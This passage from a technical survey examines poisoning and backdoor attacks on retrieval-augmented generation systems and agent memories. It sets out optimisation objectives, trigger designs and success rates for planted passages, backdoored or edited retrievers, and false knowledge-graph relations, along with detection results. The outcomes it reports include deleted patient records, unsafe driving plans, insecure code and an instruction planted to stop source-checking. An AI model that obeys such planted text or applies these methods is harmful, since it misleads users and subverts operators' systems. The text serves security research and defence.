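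The sum runs over queries without the keyword. The loss approaches zero when P scores far higher for the query with the keyword than for any query without it. The attacker then groups passages with similar embeddings and optimises one passage to replace each group. With ten planted passages, this merging raised the retrieval rate from 29.6% to 98.2%.

Unlike Chaudhari and colleagues, Xue and colleagues measured retrieval with and without the trigger. These are the shares of Natural Questions queries for which at least one planted passage reached the top ten:

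| Retriever | With a keyword | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.9% | 0.43% |
| ANCE | 74.9% | 0.18% |
| DPR | 16.9% | 0.11% |

Contriever was again the easiest retriever to attack. Even the low rates for queries without a keyword matter if the topic is rare. If one query in 1,000 mentions the topic, then out of 100,000 queries to a system using Contriever, planted passages would reach the top ten for about 100 queries on the topic and about 430 on other subjects. Most of their appearances would be accidental, and an operator might notice them in logs of unrelated questions.

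To cause refusals, the planted passages falsely suggest that the retrieved material is private, and the generator's safety training leads it to refuse. On Natural Questions queries with a keyword, GPT-4 refused 74.6% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 99.5%. Both almost never refused otherwise. Claude models best resisted false passages in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, so resistance to one kind of planted text does not guarantee resistance to another. A model that is more careful with private information may be easier to make refuse.

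To elicit biased opinions, Xue and colleagues planted real but one-sided news articles, each with a short optimised string. The share of negative responses from GPT-4 rose from 0.2% to 72% for questions about Donald Trump, from 3% to 79% for TikTok, and from 0% to 30% for Chinese people. ChatGPT's ratings of response quality hardly changed. Openly hostile text that the researchers wrote for comparison produced negative responses only 4% of the time. An operator who fact-checked the planted articles would find nothing false, because the bias comes from the choice of articles.

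### AgentPoison: a trigger made to fit the retriever

Some agents store past tasks and retrieve similar ones as examples to imitate. Each record has the earlier request as its key and the agent's action as its value. AgentPoison plants records that pair an ordinary request containing the trigger with a harmful action.

Phantom and BadRAG start from a chosen word and search for a passage to go with it. AgentPoison searches for the trigger. In the shop example, this would be like letting the attacker invent the brand name and so decide where "Velmo" moves the query. With E for the encoder, the program looks for a phrase t that minimises

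L = −average‖E(q ⊕ t) − cₙ‖ + λ · average‖E(q ⊕ t) − ē‖

The points cₙ are the centres of clusters of genuine keys, and ē is the average embedding of the triggered queries. The first term pushes triggered queries away from everything already in the store, and the second gathers them into a tight group. The weight λ balances the two. The optimization also requires that the trigger phrase lead the model to the harmful action and read fairly naturally. Because no genuine keys lie near this group, a few planted records can fill the results.

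Chen and colleagues tested the attack on three agents:

| Agent | Records in the store | Planted records | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-Driver, which plans a car's movements | 23,000 | 20 | An unsafe path after a sudden stop |
| ReAct, answering general-knowledge questions | 10,000 | 4 | A wrong or unhelpful answer |
| EHRAgent, which manages health records | 700 | 2 | Deletion of a patient's data |

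On average, 81.2% of triggered queries retrieved only planted records, and 62.6% ended in the harmful outcome. The paper's abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure but not the harm figure. It also reports a poison rate below 0.1%, but two records among 700 is nearly 0.3%. Chen and colleagues calculated that the agents lost an average of 0.74% in accuracy on queries without the trigger. The change ranged from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of about three, depending on the set-up.

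Even the 62.6% probably includes some ordinary mistakes. For the question-answering agent, any wrong or unhelpful answer counted as a success, and one version using Llama 3 70B was right only 47.5% of the time before the attack. A rival method filled that agent's retrieval results with planted records for 37% of queries but scored 64% on the final measure, close to AgentPoison's 72%. The driving results are more convincing because that agent was 83% to 93% accurate before the attack, and the attack caused unsafe paths in 55% to 60% of cases.

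The planted driving records were real cases in which stopping had been the right decision, with only the trigger added. As with BadRAG's news articles, a reviewer checking whether each record's action was sensible would have no reason to reject the record. The attacker also may not need direct access to the store. *MemoryDojo* (2026) examines an attack in which the agent encounters the poison in one session, saves it to memory and retrieves it in a later one.

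Zhang and colleagues' benchmark independently compared the three attacks. On Natural Questions, AgentPoison succeeded on 99% of the targets, BadRAG on 35% and Phantom on none. Success rates for all three were near zero when the corpus contained more correct passages, much as PoisonedRAG's had been. AgentPoison's lead makes sense because its attacker can choose a trigger that suits the retriever. Phantom's result is so far from those originally reported that the two set-ups must differ in some important way, so it does not prove that the attack never works.

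### Rare phrases and ordinary names

AgentPoison's practical drawback is that somebody has to enter the trigger phrase. A driver or a doctor is very unlikely to type it by chance, so the attacker must send the query personally or slip the phrase into text that a user passes to the agent. The wording has to be close to the attacker's phrase, but it doesn't have to be exact. When Chen and colleagues rephrased the trigger for the driving agent, planted records still filled the results for 66% of queries, down from 80%.

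If the trigger is a name such as Netflix, the attacker only has to wait for victims to type it. But the attacker can't control how the name affects the embedding, which ruled out about half of the words in Chaudhari and colleagues' test. A well-known name also has many genuine passages competing for the same queries, and users are more likely to notice the attack, as with any common trigger.

The experiments differ in how well they represent innocent users. Phantom used real test queries that naturally contained the name. In its retrieval tests, BadRAG inserted keywords at random into existing questions, most of which were presumably unrelated to the topic. Those tests show that a keyword can cause a planted document to be retrieved, but people who want to know about the topic would word their questions differently.

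### Passages meant for many questions

The attacker can make the set Q⁺ as large as they like. If it includes every query, Q⁻ is empty, so there are no queries for which the passage must avoid being retrieved. Zhong and colleagues came close to this with their gibberish passages, since a single one reached Contriever's top 20 for most unseen questions. Xue and colleagues consider such passages too conspicuous to be useful, because they would interfere with answers on every subject.

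Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, use the term "universal poisoning attacks" in another sense. Each of their planted documents belongs to one question. What is universal is the content, because the attacker can attach almost any information to the question and the retriever will still return it. They tested this in medical question answering with 225 combinations:

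- three corpora, with about 126,000, 301,000 and 2 million documents
- three retrievers, one general, one for scientific text and one for biomedical text
- five sets of medical questions
- five kinds of attached information, including invented personal details, invented diagnoses and passages about unrelated trivia

Each document was the question followed by the attached information. It reached the top two for between 58% and 100% of questions, depending on the combination. The rate varied little with the kind of information but a lot with the set of questions. With Contriever, it was close to 100% for one set and around 60% for another. Xian and colleagues measured only retrieval, not how often a generator would repeat the attached information, and the earlier results for PoisonedRAG suggest that a document can rank first without changing the answer.

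Their explanation is geometric. If the attached text p has little to do with the question q, then joining them moves the embedding sideways:

f(q ⊕ p) ≈ f(q) + v, where f(q) · v ≈ 0

The dot product of the question with the planted document is then about f(q) · f(q), the same as the question's score against itself. The measured shifts were close to a right angle, between 92° and 99°. Cosine similarity gives the planted document a lower score, because it divides by the vector's length and the sideways shift makes the vector longer. If f(q) has length 1 and v has length 0.75, the dot product stays at 1 but the cosine falls to 0.8.

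A planted document may be retrieved even with a reduced score, because genuine passages often score poorly. On the textbook corpus, the average angle between a question and Contriever's top five genuine passages was about 70°, and their dot products with the question were roughly 15% to 28% of the question's dot product with itself. The biomedical retriever, MedCPT, found closer passages, at roughly 45% to 69%, but a planted document could still score well above them.

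Xue and colleagues argue that a passage built for one question fails as soon as the user words the question differently. But when Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the medical questions, in most combinations the planted documents still reached the top two about 80% of the time. So an attacker can cover many versions of a question without a trigger, at least in a field where people ask in standard ways.

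### Is a natural trigger really a trigger?

"Backdoor" may seem too strong a term for an attack whose trigger is a word that users type anyway. A retriever is supposed to return passages about Netflix when someone asks about Netflix, so planting a bad one could simply be called targeting. Xian and colleagues call their chosen questions "triggers". By that usage, every attack in the PoisonedRAG family would count as a backdoor, and the term would no longer distinguish hidden behaviour from an ordinary false document.

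A better test is to add the word to many unrelated questions and change nothing else. If the word is a trigger, the behaviour should appear in all of them and disappear when the word is removed. AgentPoison fits this description, and so do BadRAG's retrieval tests, which inserted keywords into existing questions. PoisonedRAG and the attack by Xian and colleagues do not fit it, because each planted document depends on the content of one question.

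Phantom is a less certain case because it does not report results without the trigger. But its loss function directly rewards the difference that the trigger word makes. Passages that merely repeated the name failed, which also shows that the attack relies on more than ordinary relevance. Phantom's passage ranked in the top five for nearly every question that mentioned Netflix, which a genuine article about the company's prices would not normally do.

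The objection is strongest for BadRAG's biased-opinion attack. Removing "Trump" from a question about Trump's immigration policy also changes the subject, so the effect of the word can't be separated from the effect of the subject. A corpus full of hostile articles about a politician will tend to produce hostile answers about that politician with or without a backdoor, so "targeting a topic" describes the attack better.

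The operator can end any of these attacks by finding and deleting the planted documents. But a trigger trained into the retriever's weights would remain even if the operator replaced the entire corpus.

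## Retrieval models with a hidden trigger in their weights

A backdoored retriever is a retriever whose weights somebody has altered so that a trigger changes which passages it returns. Let θ₀ be the weights of an honest retriever, θ_b the altered weights, and E_θ(q; D) the top-k that a retriever with weights θ returns for a query q. For queries without the trigger, the attacker wants

E_θb(q; D) ≈ E_θ0(q; D)

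For queries with the trigger, the attacker wants the top-k to include certain passages or to leave out the useful ones.

Phantom and BadRAG do not change the retriever, and many words do not move a query's embedding far enough to work as a trigger. An attacker who controls the retriever's weights can decide how far a word moves the embedding.

### Contrastive training

Most embedding retrievers learn from pairs, each made up of a question and a passage that answers it. Contrastive training raises the score of the correct pair and lowers the scores of the same question with other passages, which researchers call negatives. For a question q and its correct passage p⁺, the loss is

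L = −log [ e^(S(q, p⁺)/τ) / Σ e^(S(q, p)/τ) ]

The sum runs over p⁺ and the negatives. The temperature τ is a constant that controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in score.

In the shop's original corpus, the question about returning a lamp scores 0.96 with passage A, which mentions a form, and 0.80 with passage B, which gives the 30-day deadline. Suppose somebody trains the retriever on this question with B as the correct passage, A as the only negative and τ = 0.1. The loss starts at 1.78. If training shifts the embeddings until B scores 0.95 and A scores 0.75, the loss falls to 0.13 and B ranks first. The retriever uses the same weights for every text, so its results for similar questions about refunds should improve too.

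Negatives come from two main sources. In-batch negatives are the correct passages for other questions in the same training batch, and they are usually about something else. Hard negatives, such as passage A, look relevant but do not contain the answer. Trainers often find them with a keyword search. Training on hard negatives generally produces a better retriever, but it can also make the retriever easier to backdoor.

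### How poisoned pairs create a trigger

The retriever is trained to reproduce the matches in its training pairs, whether or not they make sense. Suppose an attacker adds pairs in which every question includes the word "kindly" and the "correct" passage is always D, the one about the café. Because these questions cover many subjects and have only that word in common, the retriever can lower its loss by moving any query with "kindly" towards D. It still learns from the unaltered pairs to match all other questions by subject.

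Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Backdoor in the Loop*, write the combined loss as a clean term plus a weighted malicious term:

L(θ_b) = L_clean(θ_b) + λ · L_mal(θ_b)

L_clean is the ordinary retrieval loss on unaltered pairs. L_mal is low when triggered queries retrieve what the attacker wants, and λ sets the strength of the attack. The two terms apply mostly to different inputs, so one set of weights can do well on both. A very common trigger would make them conflict, because many clean pairs would also contain it.

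An attacker who can add training data but can't change the loss can control the balance between the clean and malicious terms in a similar way, by choosing how many poisoned pairs to add. If a share ρ of the training pairs is poisoned, the average loss is (1 − ρ) · L_clean + ρ · L_mal, which has the same balance as λ = ρ/(1 − ρ). Poisoning 20% of the pairs corresponds to λ = 0.25.

### Three routes to the weights

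An attacker can backdoor a retriever by poisoning the data on which the victim trains or fine-tunes it, without handling the model or choosing the training settings. Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Whispers in Grammars*. Clop and Teglia (2024) also attacked the fine-tuning stage in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*. Both attacks also need text in the corpus for the retriever to find.

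An attacker can instead train a retriever privately and publish it as a useful model on a site such as Hugging Face. This gives the attacker control of the data, the loss and the finished weights, but the attack only works if somebody downloads the model. *TrojanRAG* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) and *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combine a tampered model with planted text, while Xu, Hua and Xiao use a tampered model alone.

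The third route is to edit a small part of a finished retriever's weights to affect a few chosen questions. The victim would usually still download the edited model, although somebody with access to the operator's systems could also swap it in. *DisarmRAG* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) edits the retriever and also plants documents. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called CAREAttack, which can promote either planted passages or ones already in the corpus.

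| Attack | Route | Trigger | Planted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | Poisoned training data | Grammatical errors | 10,000 passages |
| Clop and Teglia | Corrupted fine-tuning | A topic | A fixed document |
| Cheng and colleagues | Tampered model | Letter strings or stock phrases | Texts supporting false answers |
| Li and colleagues | Tampered model | A word in a programming request | 10 code snippets |
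| Xu, Hua and Xiao | Tampered model | A word or symbol | None |
| Dai and colleagues | Edited weights | Chosen questions | Instructions and false passages |
| Liu and colleagues | Edited weights | Chosen questions | Optional |

Whether an attacker needs to plant a document depends more on the aim than on the route. A retriever can only return text that is in the corpus, so an attacker who wants the shop's assistant to announce a 7-day deadline needs a passage that gives that deadline. If the corpus still held an old returns policy with a 7-day limit, a backdoored retriever could return that policy, and the attacker wouldn't need to plant one. Hiding passage B wouldn't require new text either.

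### Grammatical errors as a trigger

Long and colleagues wanted a trigger that users would set off by accident. They collected 27 types of error from essays by learners of English and inserted similar errors into 20% of the training pairs, in both the question and its correct passage. Every question was still paired with the right passage, so a reviewer would find bad grammar but no mismatched pairs. The retriever learned to match ungrammatical questions with ungrammatical passages.

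They then added errors to 10,000 passages in a Wikipedia corpus of 21 million, or 0.048% of the total. Here is how often at least one of those passages reached the top five:

| Question set | Questions without errors | Questions with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% |

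On questions without grammatical errors, the backdoored retriever worked almost as well as one without the backdoor. On Natural Questions, it found a correct passage in the top five 67.4% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the clean retriever. When the questions contained errors, its rate fell to 47.9%, but some of the drop may be because bad grammar hurts any retriever. The attack success rates cover only retrieval, so they don't measure how often a generator would repeat the planted text.

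The victim's choice of negatives strongly affected the attack's success. On WebQuestions, an attacker's passage reached the top five results for only 3% of ungrammatical questions when training used in-batch negatives alone, and for 60% when it used hard negatives alone. Long and colleagues suspected that in-batch negatives accidentally gave some protection. A batch often contains several poisoned pairs, so training also pushes each ungrammatical question away from the other pairs' ungrammatical passages. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text and do not have this effect.

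To test this explanation, they trained with a mixture of both kinds of negatives and removed the poisoned passages from them. Success rose from 10% to 50%, which strongly supports the explanation. However, an attacker who only poisons data can't make the victim train this way. Training on hard negatives alone also made the backdoor easier to notice, because planted passages reached the top five for 14% of questions that contained no errors.

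When Long and colleagues tested one type of error at a time, wrong verb forms and substituted synonyms each succeeded about 20% of the time, but wrong prepositions only 2%. The attack also needs control over a fifth of all training pairs, while an outsider might get only a few into a public dataset.

### From a trigger to a chosen answer

The backdoor in TrojanRAG leads to specific false answers. Its attacker trains the retriever with one clean term and a separate malicious term for each trigger:

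R(θ) = R_clean(θ) + Σ Rᵢ(θ)

Some triggers are meaningless letter strings that the attacker types, while others are stock phrases such as "Can you tell me?" that an innocent user might enter. A language model writes passages supporting each false answer, and the attacker adds them to the corpus. To make the association easier to learn, the attacker assigns the same false answer to all questions of one type, so every triggered "who" question might lead to the same name. This makes retrieval more reliable, but the attacker can't tailor a plausible false answer to each question.

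Cheng and colleagues tested the full chain with four language models. On Natural Questions, between 76.5% and 90% of triggered questions produced exactly the attacker's answer. Stock phrases worked about as well as letter strings overall. Without an attack, the rate was between 1.5% and 5% for three of the models but 57% for the fourth, ChatGLM, so ChatGLM's 83.5% under attack is much weaker evidence that the attack works. Results on HotpotQA were lower. With Vicuna, the attacker's answer appeared for 75% of questions with letter strings and 61% with stock phrases.

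Clop and Teglia use a topic as the trigger. Their backdoored retriever maps questions on the topic to one fixed document containing instructions for the generator. The attack resembles BadRAG, but BadRAG's passages need optimised wording to score well for the topic. Clop and Teglia create the match by fine-tuning the retriever, so their document need not resemble the questions.

Programming assistants offer a more concrete example of harm. Some use RAG to find existing code that resembles a request and give it to the generator to imitate. Li and colleagues trained a retriever to associate a common word in the request, such as "file", with an unusual name in code. They then planted ten insecure code snippets containing that name in a knowledge base of about 22,000 snippets, where they made up less than 0.05% of the total.

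In the best-known result, a planted snippet reached the top five for 51.29% of requests containing the word "given", and GPT-4o wrote vulnerable code for 41.44% of those requests. Across the three trigger words in the main test, the top-five rate ranged from 37% to 51%, and GPT-4o's rate of vulnerable code ranged from 29% to 41%. The paper's introduction gives the 51.29% figure for an attacker who can see the knowledge base, but its results table lists it under an attacker who can't. If the table is right, the result is more worrying because the attack requires less information.

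GPT-4o's code was vulnerable 17.56% of the time without any attack, so the backdoor did not cause all of the 41.44%. These measurements are rough because a language model classified the code as vulnerable or safe. In a check of 100 samples, its labels matched those of human reviewers for 71% of the code they considered vulnerable and 77% of the code they considered safe. Safe code mislabeled as vulnerable could account for much of the 17.56%. Such errors are less likely to explain the increase, since the model would make them both with and without the attack.

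Each trigger word appeared in 6% to 8% of all requests, far more often than a classic backdoor trigger would. This frequency is less of a problem for the attacker when the harm is a security flaw in code that otherwise looks normal, because the programmer may not notice the flaw.

### Editing a finished retriever

Dai and colleagues targeted the retriever because they found that ordinary corpus poisoning often failed when the prompt told the generator to check retrieved passages or use its own knowledge. Operators commonly give such instructions, which cut the average success rate of earlier attacks from 82.3% to 22.3%. When the prompt included both instructions, the success rate of PoisonedRAG's black-box attack on GPT-4o mini fell from 91% to 44%.

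DisarmRAG plants false passages in the usual way, together with a separate text that tells the generator not to check them. That text has nothing to do with the user's question, so an honest retriever would not return it. Dai and colleagues therefore edit the weights until the question and the planted text have similar embeddings. Their loss has a second term that penalises any movement of the question and its close neighbours:

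L = L_match + λ · L_stable

Most of the change therefore affects the planted text. This text doesn't resemble any genuine document, so moving its embedding has little effect on other searches. On BEIR, a standard set of retrieval tests, the edited retriever's performance differed from the original's by less than 1%.

With GPT-4o mini and Natural Questions, DisarmRAG succeeded on 94% of targets, 46 percentage points more than PoisonedRAG. It succeeded on about 95% with DeepSeek R1 and 93% with QwQ, two models that reason at length before they answer. So a generator's ability to check its sources offers little protection if the retriever can deliver an instruction to stop checking. However, the attacker must corrupt both the retriever and the corpus.

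CAREAttack calculates its weight changes with a formula instead of running a full round of training. It handles many questions at once, so two edits may require the same weights to move in opposite directions. Liu and colleagues detect these conflicts, divide the questions into groups, combine the edits, and then repair side effects on other questions. They tested the method on two widely used open retrievers, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B and BGE-M3, with 100 target questions from each dataset. The edit raised the average number of target passages in the top five from 2.65 to 4.93 for Natural Questions, from 1.87 to 4.84 for MS-MARCO, and from 4.72 to 5.00 for HotpotQA.

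On HotpotQA, the target passages already filled nearly all of the top five before the edit, much as false content alone had done in Zou and colleagues' experiments. An attacker who could write to the corpus would therefore have gained almost nothing there by also editing the retriever. The method is more useful when genuine passages compete strongly for the top ranks, or when the attacker wants to promote a passage already in the corpus. Liu and colleagues give the example of a shopping platform that edits its own retriever to favour certain products.

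In DisarmRAG and CAREAttack, the trigger is an entire question, so these attacks resemble targeted attacks more than backdoors with a reusable trigger. But the cause is still hidden in the weights, so an investigator who read the planted instruction in DisarmRAG would find nothing in its wording to explain why it ranked so highly for a question on another subject.

### A backdoor with no planted text

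*Backdoor in the Loop* (September 2026) describes an attack that doesn't require write access to the corpus. The attacker supplies a tampered retriever, which the victim uses to index a clean corpus. Nothing else in the system is tampered with. The attack could suit targets that search official manuals or published scientific papers, which the attacker can read but not change.

The victim's system is an agent that searches several times before it answers. In round t, the agent reads what it has found so far and writes a new query q_t. The retriever receives the user's original question Q joined to q_t and returns new passages, which influence the agent's next query and its decision to stop. The attacker can't control the agent's queries, so a backdoor that works in one round might fail in the next. But a trigger in Q reaches the retriever in every round. If the system sent only q_t, the trigger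 might be lost after the first search, so the results depend partly on including Q each time.

Xu, Hua and Xiao trained backdoored versions of two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, using 27,500 clean examples and 2,752 poisoned ones. The triggers were the words "author" and "how" and a double hash sign. The agent was built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and searched Wikipedia. They scored the agent's answers by F1, which measures how much their words overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

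The first of the attack's three goals is to hide useful evidence. During training, the poisoned examples reward the retriever for returning passages that the original retriever considered least relevant. These are the F1 scores for the trigger "author", on 1,000 questions from each dataset:

| Dataset and retriever | Original retriever | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
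| HotpotQA, E5 | 55.5 | 54.0 | 25.6 |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 51.0 | 51.1 | 26.6 |
| TriviaQA, E5 | 72.2 | 72.4 | 46.7 |
| TriviaQA, Contriever | 70.3 | 70.0 | 46.8 |

Each of the three triggers lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points. Without a trigger, scores stayed within 2 points of the original retriever's, and the largest change was an improvement. F1 fell more on HotpotQA, probably because its questions require facts from more than one page and the agent can fail by missing any one of them.

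In these tests, the researchers inserted the trigger into existing questions, which could worsen retrieval even without a backdoor. They therefore also compared the backdoored retriever with the original on 90 unmodified questions from each dataset that already contained "author". F1 was 13.9 to 34.7 points lower with the backdoored retriever. This result is more convincing because only the retriever differed.

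The second goal is to keep one existing document in the agent's search results. The researchers chose the Wikipedia article on Pavia Cathedral and trained the retriever to return it whenever a question contained "author". For at least 99.8% of triggered questions, the article appeared in the top three results in every round, whatever the agent searched for next. F1 fell by 22.5 to 30.1 points, and the agent searched about one more time per question. In one example, the agent answered a question about the US president's helicopter with "Leonardo da Vinci", whom the article mentions.

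This version is easier to detect because the article also appeared for 1.8% to 2.7% of questions without an inserted trigger, whereas the original retriever never returned it. About 0.8% of TriviaQA questions naturally contain "author", so more than half of the article's appearances in ordinary use of that dataset would be accidental. An operator who checked the search logs might well notice the same cathedral article recurring and question it.

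The third goal is to make the agent keep searching. Xu, Hua and Xiao trained a model on records of earlier searches to predict which passages lead an agent to stop, then trained the retriever to favour passages that don't. The strongest version raised the average number of searches from 2.2 to 4.0 on HotpotQA and from 1.5 to 2.9 on TriviaQA. The amount of text the agent processed rose by 81% to 87%, and completion time by 80% to 126%. The answers also got worse, with F1 falling by 24 to 29 points. The extra work occurs only on triggered questions, and an operator can limit it by capping the number of searches.

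The attacker doesn't need to change the corpus but does need to know some of the documents in it, because the training examples use them. This is easy with Wikipedia and much harder with a company's private files. The experiments also used a single small agent. A more capable one might ignore a useless article or answer from its own knowledge, but it would still lack any evidence the retriever didn't return.

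### Looking for a backdoor

A scan of the corpus can't find a backdoor in the retriever's weights, but it may find planted text that the backdoor uses. Long and colleagues tried to filter out their planted passages with GPT-2, an early language model that can score how natural a text looks. It easily detected Zhong and colleagues' gibberish but could not distinguish planted passages with ordinary grammatical errors from genuine ones. Rewording users' questions removed the trigger but risked changing their meaning.

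Li and colleagues tested three detectors on their planted code. Activation Clustering, which looks for unusual groups of embeddings, caught 55% to 75% of the snippets. Spectral Signatures, which looks for embeddings that stand out along the direction of greatest variation, caught none. KillBadCode, which looks for unnatural tokens, removed 55% to 70%, but partly by luck, since it never identified the trigger and flagged the same tokens in a clean knowledge base.

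With no planted text to find, Xu, Hua and Xiao tested whether seven methods could distinguish triggered questions from ordinary ones by the retriever's behaviour. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures examine the embeddings of the questions. Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO try to reconstruct the trigger. Top-k instability, RAP and STRIP alter the questions and measure how the embeddings or results change. The researchers used 1,000 questions, 30 of which naturally contained "author", and measured how far each method's scores were from chance, where 0 means no separation and 50 means perfect separation:

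| Method | Separation for the evidence-hiding backdoor |
|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | 46.5 |
| Top-k instability | 44.6 |
| Activation Clustering | 41.2 |
| PICCOLO | 40.0 |
| Neural Cleanse | 38.2 |
| STRIP | 20.6 |
| RAP | 11.4 |

Five of the seven methods therefore picked up a strong signal from an undisguised backdoor. However, an attacker can weaken most of these signals considerably without disabling the backdoor.

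Even the strong results are hard to use in practice. The measure counts any consistent difference between triggered questions and the rest as a success, even when the triggered ones look more normal, and a defender wouldn't know in advance which direction to look for. It also tests whether a method can separate triggered questions from others when the retriever is already known to have a backdoor, not whether it can tell a backdoored retriever from a clean one. Neural Cleanse and PICCOLO, as adapted here, need a clean version of the retriever for comparison, and an operator who had one could use it instead of the suspect retriever.

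Further training did not remove the backdoor either. Xu, Hua and Xiao fine-tuned the retriever on 27,500 clean examples for up to 30 epochs (passes through the data), with and without first removing 30% of its smaller weights. The gap between ordinary and triggered questions remained at 23 to 30 points. Clean examples rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change how the retriever responds to it. Replacing the retriever removes the backdoor, but the operator must embed the whole corpus again because embeddings from different models aren't comparable.

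### How often do deployers use unvetted retrievers?

All the attacks that depend on a tampered download assume that operators install retrievers from strangers. Zou and colleagues considered this unlikely. Dai and colleagues disagree, and they offer the most detailed evidence:

- An industry report puts the share of enterprise AI projects that rely on open-source repositories on Hugging Face at about 15%.
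- Models that encode text account for more than 45% of downloads from Hugging Face.
- Developers have published more than 355 fine-tuned versions of BGE-M3 and 67 compressed ones. A Korean version has had more than 85,000 downloads.

Liu and colleagues add that GitHub listed 4,463 public projects under the topic of RAG in June 2026.

These figures show that third-party retrievers are plentiful and some are popular, but not how many run in live products or how many operators checked a model's origin. The 45% includes models from well-known laboratories, and a download may be only a test or an automated repeat. The 15% covers AI projects of every kind, and a project that uses a Hugging Face repository isn't necessarily using an unknown person's model. The GitHub project count is even less informative, because a RAG project can use any retriever.

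The risk is probably concentrated among operators who need something the big suppliers don't offer, such as a retriever for Korean or for legal documents. The best one available may come from an unfamiliar publisher, and good benchmark results would not rule out a backdoor. Many developers use the Safetensors file format to avoid running malicious code when they load a model. Dai and colleagues point out that this doesn't protect against a backdoor, because a backdoor consists only of numbers in the weights.

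## Poisoning the knowledge graphs used for retrieval

In the systems described so far, the retriever scores each passage separately. Some RAG systems search a knowledge graph as well as, or instead of, passages. A knowledge graph stores facts as entities joined by relations. An entity can be a person, a product or a place, and each fact is a triple (head, relation, tail), such as (Cardiff, located in, Wales). The system can follow this triple to (Wales, located in, United Kingdom) and find that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom. An ordinary retriever can miss this connection when the two facts are in different passages and only one passage resembles the question.

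### Extracted graphs and stored graphs

In one design, a language model builds the graph from documents. The best-known example is Microsoft's GraphRAG, which *From Local to Global* (2024) introduced for questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies* (2025) sets out how it builds the index:

1. Software cuts the documents into passages.
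2. A language model extracts entities, relations and claims from each passage.
3. Software combines them into one graph.
4. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities, which are groups of closely connected entities.
5. A language model writes a summary of each community, working up from the smallest.

Global search answers broad questions from the community summaries. Local search finds the entities closest to the question and collects their descriptions and relations, along with related summaries and passages.

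The other design uses an existing graph of facts, such as Wikidata. The retriever typically finds the entity named in the question and follows relations from it. The public can edit Wikidata, so an attacker can add a false triple directly, without getting a language model to extract it from a document.

### One false relation among four entities

Suppose the shop's graph has four entities: Velmo lamps, Pell lamps (another invented brand), and two manufacturers, Halden and Corvin. It has two relations, (Velmo, maker, Halden) and (Pell, maker, Corvin). The entity descriptions say that Halden gives a five-year guarantee and repairs its lamps, while Corvin gives a one-year guarantee and does no repairs. An attacker then plants a false notice that Corvin has taken over production of Velmo lamps, which adds the relation (Velmo, maker, Corvin).

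| Question | Original answer | Answer using the false relation |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes Velmo lamps? | Halden | Corvin |
| How long is the guarantee on a Velmo lamp? | Five years | One year |
| Will the maker repair a Velmo lamp? | Yes | No |
| Which other lamps does Velmo's maker produce? | None | Pell |
| How long is the guarantee on a Pell lamp? | One year | One year |

One relation changes four answers, even though the notice does not mention guarantees or repairs. Everything else in the graph about Corvin is true, so someone who checked Corvin's guarantee would find no error.

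In an extracted graph, the notice's false claim has to survive several rounds of rewriting. The language model must extract the false relation, and the software must match the notice's "Velmo" to the entity already in the graph. The system may then add the claim to Velmo's description, alongside the genuine information about Halden. Because the new relation connects two previously separate pairs of entities, the clustering algorithm may put all four in one community, whose summary might name Corvin as the maker of both brands. Local search can then retrieve the relation, and global search can retrieve the summary.

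In a stored graph, the retriever can immediately follow the new triple from Velmo to Corvin, and then to the one-year guarantee. Both designs still contain the genuine relation, so the generator may receive two makers for Velmo and have to choose between them. The table assumes it chooses Corvin.

### What extraction does to a planted text

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, tested PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG, GraphRAG and LightRAG, a lighter graph-based system. They used four sets of about 300 questions, each requiring more than one fact, and planted five texts per question. PoisonedRAG succeeded on 70% to 97% of the questions with ordinary RAG, and on 57% to 68% with the two graph-based systems.

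They give three reasons. The extraction step often paraphrases or shortens PoisonedRAG's copy of the question. The language model may also omit the false claim, especially when it reads a true version at the same time. Finally, GraphRAG favours relations between entities that have many other relations, and an entity that appears only in a planted text has few. In the shop example, Corvin already had a connection to Pell lamps, whereas an invented manufacturer would have had none.

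### One planted relation for many questions

Liang and colleagues then designed GRAGPoison, an attack on graphs that exploits relations shared by several questions. In one of their examples, the questions of how to detect the malware Stuxnet and how to limit its damage both depend on which technique it uses, so a false relation naming another technique can make both answers wrong.

The attacker doesn't see the graph, so they use a language model to infer which relations the target questions probably depend on. They then repeatedly pick the relation that covers the most questions not yet covered. For each chosen relation, they plant text that presents a false alternative as a recent change. They also plant texts that connect the false entity to others, to give it more relations and a higher rank.

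These are the success rates when GPT-4o wrote the planted text:

| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GRAGPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

GRAGPoison therefore did about as well on GraphRAG as PoisonedRAG did on ordinary RAG. These figures count any wrong answer as a success, but when the researchers counted only a particular false answer as a success, GRAGPoison still succeeded on 74% to 95% of the targets.

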